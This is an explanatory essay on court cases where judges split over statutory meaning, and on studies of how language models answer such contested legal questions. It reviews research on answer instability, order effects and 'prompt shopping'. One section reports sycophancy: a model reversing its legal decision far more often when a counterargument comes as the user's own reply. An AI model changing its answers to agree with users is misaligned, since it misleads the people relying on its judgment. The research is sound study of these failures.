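- Government: ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C
- Pulsifer: ¬(A ∧ B ∧ C)

Justice Kagan compared Pulsifer's reading to the sum 5 − (2 + 1), in which a student adds the numbers in parentheses before subtracting. The statute has no parentheses, so the reader has to decide whether they belong there.

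Among the federal courts of appeals, the Fifth, Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Circuits had taken the government's view, and the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh had taken Pulsifer's. In early 2023, a defendant with his record would have met the criterion in Florida but not in Texas. The Supreme Court ruled for the government, six to three. Justice Kagan, a liberal, wrote for herself and five conservatives, and Justice Gorsuch, a conservative, dissented with the other two liberals, so politics does not easily explain the vote.

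The table applies both readings to some invented records. All the offenses are recent enough to count.

| Prior record | A | B | C | Meets the criterion: government | Meets the criterion: Pulsifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nonviolent two-point offense | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three nonviolent two-point offenses | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| One three-point offense | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
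| One violent two-point offense | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three two-point offenses, one of them violent | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two three-point offenses (Pulsifer's record) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Five violent three-point offenses | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One three-point offense and one violent two-point offense | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The two readings give the same result only for defendants who have none of the items or all of them. Gorsuch cited US Sentencing Commission estimates, based on 2021 data, that about 44% of drug offenders would be eligible for the safety valve on the government's reading and about 66% on Pulsifer's. Under the law before 2018, the figure was about 33%.

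The dictionary could not settle the dispute, because both parties quoted the same dictionary definition of "and". Kagan thought grammar allowed both readings. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination. But a hospital that tells a patient not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before a procedure forbids each of the three, and even Pulsifer's lawyer agreed that he would not eat and drink beforehand just because he had not smoked. People understand both sentences because they know why someone would say them. Kagan concluded that the reader has to look at what A, B and C contain.

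Gorsuch thought Pulsifer's reading was much more natural, and noted that the government had admitted this in the lower courts. Three of the other safety-valve criteria use "or" where any one item is enough to disqualify a defendant. For example, a defendant fails if he was "an organizer, leader, manager, or supervisor" of others in the crime. Gorsuch inferred that Congress meant something else by "and". Kagan replied that Congress had written the "or" in 1994 and the "and" in 2018, and that the later drafters may not have matched their conjunctions to the earlier text.

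### Does Pulsifer's reading make A redundant?

Kagan's main argument used the canon that every part of a statute should have some effect. On Pulsifer's reading, a defendant is disqualified only if he has all of A, B and C. But anyone with B has at least three points, and anyone with C has at least two more, so a defendant with both has at least five and automatically meets A, which requires more than four. The list "A, B and C" would therefore disqualify the same people as "B and C", and Congress could have left A out. On the government's reading, A has an effect because it disqualifies a defendant with three nonviolent two-point offenses, who has neither B nor C.

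Gorsuch denied that B and C always add up to five points. Under the guidelines, judges do not count some convictions, including old ones and those from foreign or tribal courts. Suppose a defendant finished a two-year sentence twenty years ago and has a recent violent two-point offense. The old conviction adds nothing to his score, so he has only two points in total and does not have A. Gorsuch said that he still has "a prior 3-point offense", because a two-year sentence is the kind that carries three points. He therefore has B and C without A. On Pulsifer's reading he meets the criterion because he does not have A, and he would fail it if Congress had left A off the list.

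Kagan answered that an offense is a three-point offense only if it adds three points to the defendant's total. The old conviction adds none, so this defendant does not have B. On Pulsifer's reading, he would meet the criterion with or without A on the list, so A is again redundant.

So the argument about "and" also depends on what "3-point offense" means. Both justices again quoted the same statutory words, under which an offense's points are "as determined under the sentencing guidelines". Kagan read the guidelines as a single calculation in which an old conviction never receives points. Gorsuch read them as first assigning points to each offense and then leaving some out of the total. He complained that Kagan's reading added words to the statute, so that B covered only an offense "that scores 3 criminal history points".

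Kagan also pointed out that Gorsuch's way of counting could hurt defendants. A defendant might have a recent violent two-point offense, two other recent two-point offenses, and the same twenty-year-old conviction. He has A because he has six points, and C because one of the two-point offenses was violent. If the old conviction counts as a three-point offense, he also has B and is disqualified even on Pulsifer's reading, because of a conviction that the guidelines tell judges to ignore. Gorsuch accepted that some people might prefer a different arrangement but saw nothing absurd in this one.

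Her other argument was about the criterion's purpose, which is to separate defendants with worse records from those with better ones. On Pulsifer's reading, the defendant in the table with five violent three-point offenses meets the criterion, because all his crimes were too serious to be two-point offenses. The defendant with one three-point offense and one violent two-point offense does not. Gorsuch replied that simple formulas always produce some odd results, and that the government's reading does too. Under that reading, a sentence of exactly 13 months for a nonviolent crime leaves a defendant eligible, but one more day disqualifies him. He added that a violent offender who met this criterion would still have to meet four others, and that the judge could still give him a long sentence.

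Kagan probably had the stronger argument about redundancy, since a conviction that scores zero points is an odd thing to call a three-point offense. Her claim that the text in context allows "just one plausible" reading is harder to accept, because three courts of appeals and three justices had adopted the other. The claim mattered because the rule of lenity has courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. Gorsuch would have applied the rule if any reasonable doubt remained, while Kagan held that it did not apply because no genuine ambiguity was left. So the two sides disagreed about whether the provision was ambiguous as well as about what it meant.

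Both opinions would have passed a quotation check, because each sets out all five criteria accurately. Of the four parts of a legal argument, the opinions shared the text and the facts, but each relied on a different interpretive premise to reach its conclusion about Pulsifer's sentence.

### Which sense of a word?

The judges in *Pulsifer* disagreed about how the parts of a sentence fit together, but sometimes judges disagree about a single ordinary word. Under federal law, a drug trafficker who "uses or carries a firearm" in connection with the crime must spend at least five years in prison. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), a case before the U.S. Supreme Court, a man was transporting marijuana for sale in his truck with a handgun locked in the glove compartment. In a second case that the Court decided at the same time, the guns were in the trunk of a car.

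Justice Breyer, writing for five justices, held that people carry a gun when they knowingly bring it along in their vehicle. He cited dictionaries, the Bible and *Robinson Crusoe*, and the Court searched newspaper databases for sentences that contained forms of "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon". It found thousands, and a sample suggested that perhaps more than a third were about carrying guns in cars. (Some judges have since put questions about ordinary meaning to chatbots.)

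Justice Ginsburg, writing for the other four justices, argued that carrying a firearm means having it on one's person, ready to use as a weapon. She also cited a dictionary, and she asked what "carry" meant in the other two-thirds of the newspaper sentences. Two conservatives, Rehnquist and Scalia, joined her, and a third, Thomas, sided with Breyer.

Both senses of "carry" are ordinary English. Someone can carry groceries home in the trunk of a car, and a police officer who says she never carries a gun off duty probably doesn't mean that she never drives with one. The newspaper search showed that writers use "carry" in Breyer's sense, but not which sense Congress used in this statute, so Ginsburg could have conceded the finding without losing the argument.

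A quotation check would have confirmed the words "carries a firearm" for both sides, and both sides' dictionary definitions too, because dictionaries list both senses. An AI system that quoted the statute and one of those definitions would appear to have supported every step. The overseer would have to know that another definition existed and ask why the system had not chosen it.

### Dictionary or context?

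In the next case, the judges agreed on the words' dictionary meaning but disagreed about whether it settled the matter. John Yates, a commercial fisherman, had caught red grouper that were smaller than the law allowed. An officer found the fish and told him to keep them as evidence, but Yates had the crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a law that Congress had passed after the Enron accounting scandal. The law makes it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation.

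SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States* (2015) records that the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a "tangible object" in this law means one used to record or preserve information. That definition covers a hard drive but not a grouper, even though nobody doubted that a fish is an object people can touch.

Justice Ginsburg reasoned that the neighboring words narrow the phrase. "Record" and "document" suggest things that hold information, and so do some of the verbs, because the law also covers anyone who falsifies the object or makes a false entry in it. According to The New York Times, she said from the bench that people may fry a fish but can hardly make a false entry in one.

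Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Yates*, thought the phrase had its ordinary, broad meaning. The other words already cover records and documents, so in her view "tangible object" covers the rest of the physical evidence that someone might want to destroy. She cited earlier decisions applying the phrase in this law to a corpse and a cement mixer, and noted that courts had read similar phrases in their rules of procedure to cover handguns, heroin and cattle.

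The vote was five to four, but only three justices joined Ginsburg's opinion. Justice Alito, the fifth vote, wrote separately. A quotation check would not reveal that Ginsburg's opinion was therefore a plurality opinion.

*Yates* also shows that an accurate quotation can leave out the evidence for one side. SCOTUSblog's summary quotes the law as applying to anyone who "knowingly . . . destroys . . . any record, document, or tangible object". That is an ordinary way to shorten a long sentence, and a program that allows ellipses would accept it. But the second ellipsis replaces the words about falsifying and false entries, on which Ginsburg relied. An AI system that quoted this version and concluded that Yates was guilty would hide one of the best arguments against its conclusion. Quoting the whole sentence would avoid this, though the overseer would still need to see why the extra verbs mattered.

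### Which comparison tests "because of"?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to fire someone "because of" that person's sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether this protects employees fired for being gay or transgender. For the purposes of the case, the parties accepted that "sex" in 1964 referred to the biological distinction between male and female, so the dispute was over the meaning of "because of".

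The majority applied a standard test for causation, which asks whether the result would have been different if one thing had been different. Consider an employer who fires gay men and lesbians and keeps everyone else:

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Fired | Kept |
| Woman | Kept | Fired |

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, compared a man and a woman who are both attracted to men. If the employer fires the man and keeps the woman, the man's sex made the difference. Having another reason as well does not excuse the employer, because the law does not require sex to be the only cause.

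Justice Alito objected that the man and the woman in this comparison differ in sexual orientation as well as in sex, as OnLabor's *Opinion Summary* explains. To test the effect of sex alone, Alito would compare a gay man with a lesbian. The employer fires them both, so in his view sex makes no difference.

The table lists three facts about each employee: their sex, the sex they are attracted to, and whether those two are the same. Any two of these facts determine the third, so changing a person's sex must also change one of the other two. Gorsuch held constant the sex the employee was attracted to, while Alito held constant whether the employee was gay. Neither the words "because of" nor the causation test on its own determines which comparison to make.

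Justice Kavanaugh dissented on a different ground, that courts should give the phrase its everyday meaning. He wrote that "in common parlance" two of the employees "were fired because they were gay, not because they were men". The employees won six to three. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Chief Justice Roberts and four liberals joined Gorsuch, and Justice Thomas joined Alito.

All three opinions relied on the same provision, so checking the quotations would not have distinguished them. Checking the precedents on causation would not have either. Once the majority and Alito had each chosen a comparison, their arguments were close to deductions.

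### Which of two statutes gives way?

Quoting one provision is not enough when another may change its effect. Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination on grounds including sex and gender reassignment. The earlier Gender Recognition Act 2004 allows a trans person to obtain a certificate, and section 9(1) gives the holder their acquired gender "for all purposes". But section 9(3) allows exceptions in the 2004 Act or in "any other enactment".

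In *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered whether a trans woman with a gender recognition certificate is a "woman" under the Equality Act. As Brown and Abas (2025) note in *A matter of biology*, the case began with a dispute over guidance on a 2018 Scottish law that sets targets for the number of women on public boards. A campaign group challenged the Scottish government's guidance because it counted trans women with certificates toward those targets.

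A single Scottish judge upheld the guidance in December 2022, and three appeal judges did the same in November 2023. They reasoned that "for all purposes" applied to the Equality Act because nothing in that Act clearly displaced it. The appeal judges suggested that "woman" might have a biological meaning in some sections and include certificate holders in others.

All five justices of the UK Supreme Court disagreed. They held that a later law can make an exception under section 9(3) without stating it expressly, if applying the certificate rule would make the later law incoherent or unworkable. They also held that "woman" must have the same meaning throughout the Equality Act, and reasoned that this meaning had to be biological because the sections on pregnancy could not work otherwise. They added that employers and service providers would have no practical way to apply the other reading,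 since they cannot ask whether someone has a certificate. The justices noted that trans people have separate protection under the heading of gender reassignment.

Everyone accepted that section 9(3) permits exceptions, but it does not specify how clear an exception must be. The judges on each side relied on an unstated view of what it takes to make one. The Scottish judges looked for a clear sign in the Equality Act, while the Supreme Court was willing to infer the exception from the problems that would arise without it.

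An answer that quoted only "for all purposes" would have passed a quotation check and looked conclusive. The check cannot detect that another subsection or statute also matters. An overseer also could not have told from the Supreme Court's vote that the question was contested, because that court was unanimous. Across the three courts, five judges took one view and four took the other.

### Does a background presumption apply?

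In the last case, some judges relied on a premise about how Congress behaves. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president to take various measures against foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. One is to "regulate . . . importation". In 2025 President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

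Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which presumes that Congress does not grant extraordinary powers in vague language. A president who claims such a power must therefore point to clear authorization. They thought this applied with particular force to tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but thought the ordinary methods of reading statutes were enough to reach it without the presumption.

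All six accepted several arguments from the text. Congress regularly mentions duties in its tariff laws, but imposing duties is not among the nine things the Act says the president may do. The government could find no other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Act also covers exports as well as imports, so if "regulate" included taxing, the president could tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, summarizes the holding as based on the meaning of "regulate" and the statutory context.

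Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, read "regulate" as including tariffs. He argued, among other things, that because the Act allows the president to ban imports, it should also allow the milder step of taxing them. He also argued that the presumption should not apply in foreign affairs. Thomas added in a separate dissent that the Constitution lets Congress hand over its power to set import duties, since importing goods is a privilege and not a right.

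Two justices on the winning side read the same dictionary definition in opposite ways. Roberts quoted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines "regulate" as to "fix, establish, or control" something or to "adjust by rule". He thought the definition was broad, but that people do not usually take it to include taxation. Gorsuch quoted the same definition and wrote that "tariffs do just that", because they set rules that control imports. He still voted with Roberts because he thought the Act was not clear enough to satisfy the presumption.

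A quotation check would have accepted the phrase "regulate . . . importation" no matter who quoted it, although the ellipsis replaces sixteen words and the quotation stops just before "or exportation", which the majority used against the government. The check could also have misled an overseer about the presumption. Most of what Roberts wrote is the opinion of the Court, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part about major questions. If a database labeled the whole document as the majority opinion, those pages would appear to be binding. An AI system could then quote them accurately as support for the claim that the Court rejected the tariffs under the major questions doctrine, even though half of the majority declined to rely on it.

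### What the quotations did settle

The exact words were still useful in all six cases because they showed the judges where they disagreed. In *Bostock*, nobody had to argue about the meaning of "sex", and in *Yates* nobody had to argue about whether a fish is an object. The words also ruled out many answers, including some that a careless person or AI system might give. For each case, the table lists the kind of step that divided the judges, an example that both readings accept, and an example that both reject.

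| Case | Hidden step | Both readings accept | Both readings reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pulsifer* | Whether "does not have" applies to each item or only to the combination | A defendant with none of the three items meets the criterion | A defendant with all three meets it |
| *Muscarello* | Which sense of a word applies | A dealer with a gun in his coat pocket carries it | A dealer who left his gun at home carries it |
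| *Yates* | Whether context narrows the dictionary meaning | A hard drive is a tangible object | A spoken lie is a tangible object |
| *Bostock* | Which comparison tests causation | Firing a woman for being a woman is illegal | Firing someone only for being late is sex discrimination |
| *For Women Scotland* | Which of two statutes gives way | Someone born female who has no certificate is a "woman" under the Equality Act | A trans woman without a certificate is a "woman" under that Act |
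| *Learning Resources* | Whether a presumption about delegated power applies | The president may block some imports in a declared emergency | He may use the Act without declaring an emergency |

An overseer with the quoted words could reject an AI answer that made one of the mistakes in the last column, without taking sides in the dispute before the court. In Solum's terms, the words made the law at least underdeterminate. Most of the judges would have gone further and said that the law, properly read, gave one right answer, but they needed more than the quoted words to show it.

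The exact words can also force a party to give up a bad argument. In the early safety-valve cases, according to Gorsuch, the government's main argument, and sometimes its only one, was that "and" in the list meant "or". The Ninth Circuit rejected this in 2021. The government then argued that "does not have" applies to each item separately, which gives the same result without changing the meaning of "and". The Supreme Court adopted this reading.

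## How do AI systems answer questions on which judges split?

Researchers can have a language model decide *Pulsifer* twenty times, with no memory of its earlier answers, to see whether it always rules for the government. Nobody could have tested Justice Kagan this way. Researchers can also reword the question, swap the order of the arguments, or give one side a better advocate. If the answer changes while the law and the facts stay the same, the model has no settled interpretive premise for that question.

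### Twenty identical questions

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names to make the case harder for the tested models to recognize. The researchers then asked three models 20 times, in exactly the same words, which party should win each case.

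The answers varied even at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and at zero a model should always choose the most likely one. One possible cause of the variation is that the provider's computers add up numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the rounding errors occasionally change a word.

A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature cannot be set to zero, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 28% of them.

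This definition is strict because a model that favors the same party 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of deviating at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). Gemini 1.5 was therefore not choosing at random on half the questions. But most users ask only once and cannot tell whether they received the model's usual answer or a rare one.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which one model reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them, only different weight given to the arguments or interests involved. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the expert read, so this is closer to an impression than a measurement, but it is the most important result for anyone who checks quotations.

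All three models gave unstable answers to a question about free speech in advertising and other commercial activity. Under a Supreme Court precedent, a restriction on such speech must be "no more extensive than is necessary to serve the state interest". The models found that the restriction met this standard when they upheld it, and that it did not when they ruled for the other side. Either answer could quote the standard word for word and pass a quotation check. Both would probably pass a support check too, unless the checker had her own view of how much restriction was necessary.

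A stable answer does not show that the law is settled. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the questions, and judges had disagreed on all of them. Unstable answers are not a reliable sign of unsettled law either, because instability varied so much between models. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

The models agreed with the court's majority 46–54% of the time, which is unsurprising for cases that divided the judges. They agreed with one another far more often, 70–79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's summaries may have tilted some questions toward one side, or that models with similar training tend to give similar answers. In either case, an overseer who checks one model's answer against another's will often find that they agree, but learn little about what a court would do.

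By the time a conference on AI and law published the paper in 2026, all these models were out of date. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides a newer measurement. Models repeatedly decided 15 divided cases from the facts and the central legal question, with no arguments from either side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer in 95–97% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 89–93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89–92%, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. Some small models did so in little more than 70%. These are percentages of runs, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures, which are percentages of questions. Still, even fairly recent leading models sometimes changed their answers on hard cases for no legal reason.

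### Better advocates and a different order

Suttle and Lillis's main experiment imitated the way courts normally hear both sides before deciding. They took five cases each from the US courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, and each wrote several short arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty "judges", various models at various reasoning settings, then read the facts with one argument for each side and picked a winner.

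The researchers assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out. If the choice of advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time. The stronger advocate won 58–71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. The 58% average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure counts whichever advocate won more often as the stronger one, and with samples of this size chance alone would produce an average of about 54%.

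Judges are supposed to listen to arguments, so better advocacy should have some effect. Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how much effect is right, and they did not test human judges for comparison. But a tenant who argues her own case against a landlord's lawyer has good reason to worry about a judge that sides with the better advocate nine times out of ten.

A judge is harder to defend if it changes its decision when the same two arguments arrive in the opposite order. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order reversed. With leading models as judges, the winner changed in 11–18% of contests. The highest rate, 58%, came from a very small model with almost no reasoning.

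Some of these reversals would have happened even if the order had stayed the same. If a model gives its usual answer 92% of the time, two identical runs can disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 11% may therefore be ordinary variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, gave its usual answer in 97% of runs, so ordinary variation would explain a disagreement rate of at most 6%. But it picked a different winner in 18% of the reversed trials, so the order probably affected its choice. This comparison is rough because the researchers measured consistency without any arguments in the prompt.

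An overseer may also test an answer by arguing against it. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without arguments, then showed it GPT-5.1's argument for the losing side. At the higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when they presented the argument in a new conversation, and in 55% when they presented it as the user's reply to the model's own decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their decisions in 6–19% of trials in both cases. So if a model changes its answer after a lawyer objects, that does not by itself show that her objection was good.

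The researchers also classified each advocate's main argument by whether it relied on the text, the law's purpose, precedent, or fit with the rest of the legal system. Text-based arguments won most often and purpose-based ones least often. This may be only because advocates argue from purpose when the text is against them. But if the judge models are more likely to rule for an argument because it relies on the text, they would tend to favor the side that can quote the statute, which in *Riggs* was the grandson who had poisoned his grandfather.

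Human experts did not provide a clear standard for judging the models. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of a case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did. The models also consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last.

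### Asking a chatbot what a word means

Some judges have used chatbots for a narrower question, the ordinary meaning of a word or phrase. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline, and his insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, wrote in a concurrence that he had asked a chatbot, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he found the answer helpful, but the issue did not decide the case. In *U.S. v. Deleon*, he asked the same question about "physically restrained", because the court had to decide whether those words cover threatening someone with a gun.

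Newsom reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of writing, from Hemingway's novels to "gossip rags and comment threads", and so can predict how ordinary people use words. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes that an earlier study had put to more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each dispute. The researchers gave the disputes to 15 models, phrasing the question in nine ways. In one phrasing, they asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the options to "no or yes", asked whether he was *not* covered, or asked whether the model agreed that he was.

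Across 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, the model gave the same answer to all nine phrasings in only nine. This overstates the inconsistency, because some of the phrasings contain double negatives that would confuse people too. Without the four most troublesome phrasings, the answers were unanimous in 33% of combinations. Most of the models were small, all are now old, and the researchers scored only the first word of each answer, which left no room for reasoning.

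GPT-4, the strongest model by most measures, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine phrasings in 68 of the 138 disputes. In the other 70, two or more phrasings produced the opposite answer. A lawyer could try different wordings until the chatbot favored her client and show the court only that final exchange, a practice that Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". A judge who checked her transcript would find that she had quoted the chatbot accurately, but would not see the earlier answers.

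GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. With the plainest phrasing and the most favorable cutoff between yes and no, it matched the majority view in 83% of the disputes. A program that always answered "covered" would have scored 61%. In one dispute where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority, an artist filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of the people did.

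According to Harvard Law School, Newsom's opinions inspired a student named Chen to run experiments that also led her to argue that models are less stable as "ordinary readers" than many people assume. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman use Newsom's two opinions as case studies and argue that better interfaces could reduce uncritical reliance on models' answers.

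The answer to Newsom's question is a definition of "landscaping", which is another text, and somebody still has to decide whether a trampoline sunk into a lawn falls under it. This would be true even if chatbots gave the same definition every time, and even leaving aside the objection that their output is not interpretation at all.

### One answer to an ambiguous question

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about it. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" under a 2023 law, and it asked ChatGPT rather than review each book by hand.

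People and courts settle the meaning of ambiguous words all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often do the same to be useful. But they see three differences between models and people or courts. Models are so cheap and convenient that one system's habits can affect a huge number of decisions. Users often treat a model's polished answer as final. And institutions usually settle meanings through recognizable procedures, with named authors whose decisions others can contest or appeal. In *Pulsifer*, for example, anyone who reads the majority opinion can also read Gorsuch's dissent.

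The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often this causes harm, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results make the concern more concrete. A user who asks the question about commercial speech once sees a single well-argued opinion and may not know that another run could produce the opposite answer. Seeing all 20 answers would show the user that the question has two defensible answers.

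### Do models become less confident when experts disagree?

If models reported lower confidence on contested questions, an overseer could cope with this by accepting the confident answers and sending the others to a lawyer. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* that this would not work well, at least with the models they tested.

French courts sometimes apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it. In one study, researchers paired 1,015 passages from judgments with articles that the court might have been applying. Two legal experts judged whether each passage applied the article, a task close to checking whether a quoted law supports a claim. They disagreed on 339 pairs (33%), which a third expert then settled.

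The best combination of models wrongly reported that the court had applied the article for 66 pairs, and the experts had disagreed on 45 of those. That share is high partly because most of the pairs where the right answer was "no" were disputed. The models made this mistake on 14.3% of the disputed "no" pairs and 8.4% of the undisputed ones. More worryingly, they were no less confident on disputed pairs, where the gap between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy was about twice as large.

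In one disputed pair, a court had called a copy of a credit agreement only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase that also appears in Article 1361 of the Civil Code. One expert concluded that the court was applying that article. The other two disagreed, because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof. The models chose Article 1361 with 87% confidence.

The researchers deliberately made the task hard by keeping only pairs that an earlier model, o3, had classified as applications of the article. Most of the models they combined were also small. A current leading model might estimate its own uncertainty better, but this study gives no evidence either way. Calling the disputed answers mistakes is also a problem, because the "right" answer in those cases was whatever the third expert decided.

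### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs of an experiment in which US federal judges followed it 52% of the time.

Klerman and Spamann had designed the experiment and run it with 61 judges. In it, a woman is seriously injured in a car her friend is driving. The court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she receives the full amount, but Kansas law at the time limited her to $250,000. The friends both live in one state, and the accident happens in the other. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

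In some versions the case is before a court in Wyoming, where the firm rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it is before a court in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. For the South Dakota versions, Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the friends' shared home state as the correct answer, because South Dakota's highest court had chosen it in two earlier cases. They also varied which state was the friends' home and which was the site of the accident, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic. GPT-5 received the same briefs and legal sources as the judges.

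| | Wyoming | South Dakota |
|---|---|---|
| Type of law | Firm rule | Flexible standard |
| Answer scored as correct | Law of the accident state | Law of the shared home state |
| Judges who gave it | 10 of 13 | 22 of 48 |
| GPT-5 runs that gave it | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-4.1 runs that gave it | None | All |

The judges did much better under the firm rule, but only 13 of the 61 worked with it. The overall 52% therefore mostly reflects how they used the flexible standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that this standard has only one correct answer. Under the legal commentary that South Dakota follows, the shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and judges should also consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place. One judge who applied Kansas law wrote that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place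 in Kansas, and that the shared home was trivial by comparison.

If South Dakota law allows that answer, the judges who gave it used discretion the law gave them. At the extreme, if either state's law was always acceptable, only three decisions, all under the Wyoming rule, would clearly depart from the law. The truth is probably in between. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions scored as wrong, the judge overlooked the shared home because one of the friends had moved after the accident. That is an ordinary mistake, since the test looks at where they lived at the time of the accident. Other judges may have wanted to avoid a limit on damages that seemed unfair to a badly injured woman.

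Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro made such mistakes, which probably makes them more dependable than a hurried judge at applying a rule like Wyoming's. The South Dakota result is harder to interpret. GPT-5 always took "most significant relationship" to mean the shared home state, a reasonable interpretation supported by good precedents. Its hundred identical decisions show that it applied this interpretation consistently, but they don't show that the law required it.

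### Why consistency is not enough

GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state in every run, whether the case was in South Dakota or Wyoming. Its choice of law was consistent, but in Wyoming it was wrong every time. The researchers could tell because the right answer under Wyoming's rule is known. For a contested provision, there is no agreed answer that would reveal such a mistake.

A developer could make any system perfectly stable by saving its first answer to each question and repeating it. If the first answer to the question about commercial speech happened to uphold the restriction, every later user would get that answer too. This has some value, because people in the same position would be treated the same. But the reasons for the answer would be no better, and nobody would see the opposing answer that a second run might have produced.

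A model that applies one settled rule correctly may still misapply another. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on cases governed by older or newer versions of a statute. All nine main configurations scored above 70% when the new version applied and below 25% when the old one did. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the older law. Quoting the statute would help here, because an overseer could compare the date of the quoted version with the date of the events.

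Experiments on settled law also tend to remove the conflict that makes a question contested. In *Judge AI*, an earlier study, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he was guilty of aiding its crimes if he had not specifically directed his help toward them. The tribunal's appeal judges had given conflicting answers in different cases. Each run included only one of two conflicting precedents, and GPT-4o tended to follow whichever one it received.

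A lower court with only one binding precedent should follow it. But a lawyer preparing the real appeal would have found both decisions and had to argue about which was right. An AI research tool that retrieved only one could quote it accurately, apply it correctly and reach the same conclusion every time. If it had retrieved the other, it might have reached the opposite conclusion just as consistently.

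Posner thinks humans should decide the closest cases, even if a machine would be more consistent. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said he would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it" than leave such a case to a language model. He meant the coin figuratively. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge, James Shull, who tossed an actual coin to settle a child custody dispute, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench.

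## Who would notice the hidden step?

An unstated interpretive premise does little harm if someone points it out before the overseer acts on the answer. In a court case, several people have a reason to look for it, starting with the opposing lawyer. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease has to find it herself. Researchers do not seem to have studied how well people in her position find such premises, but they have studied what readers do with citations on more ordinary questions.

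### What citations do to trust

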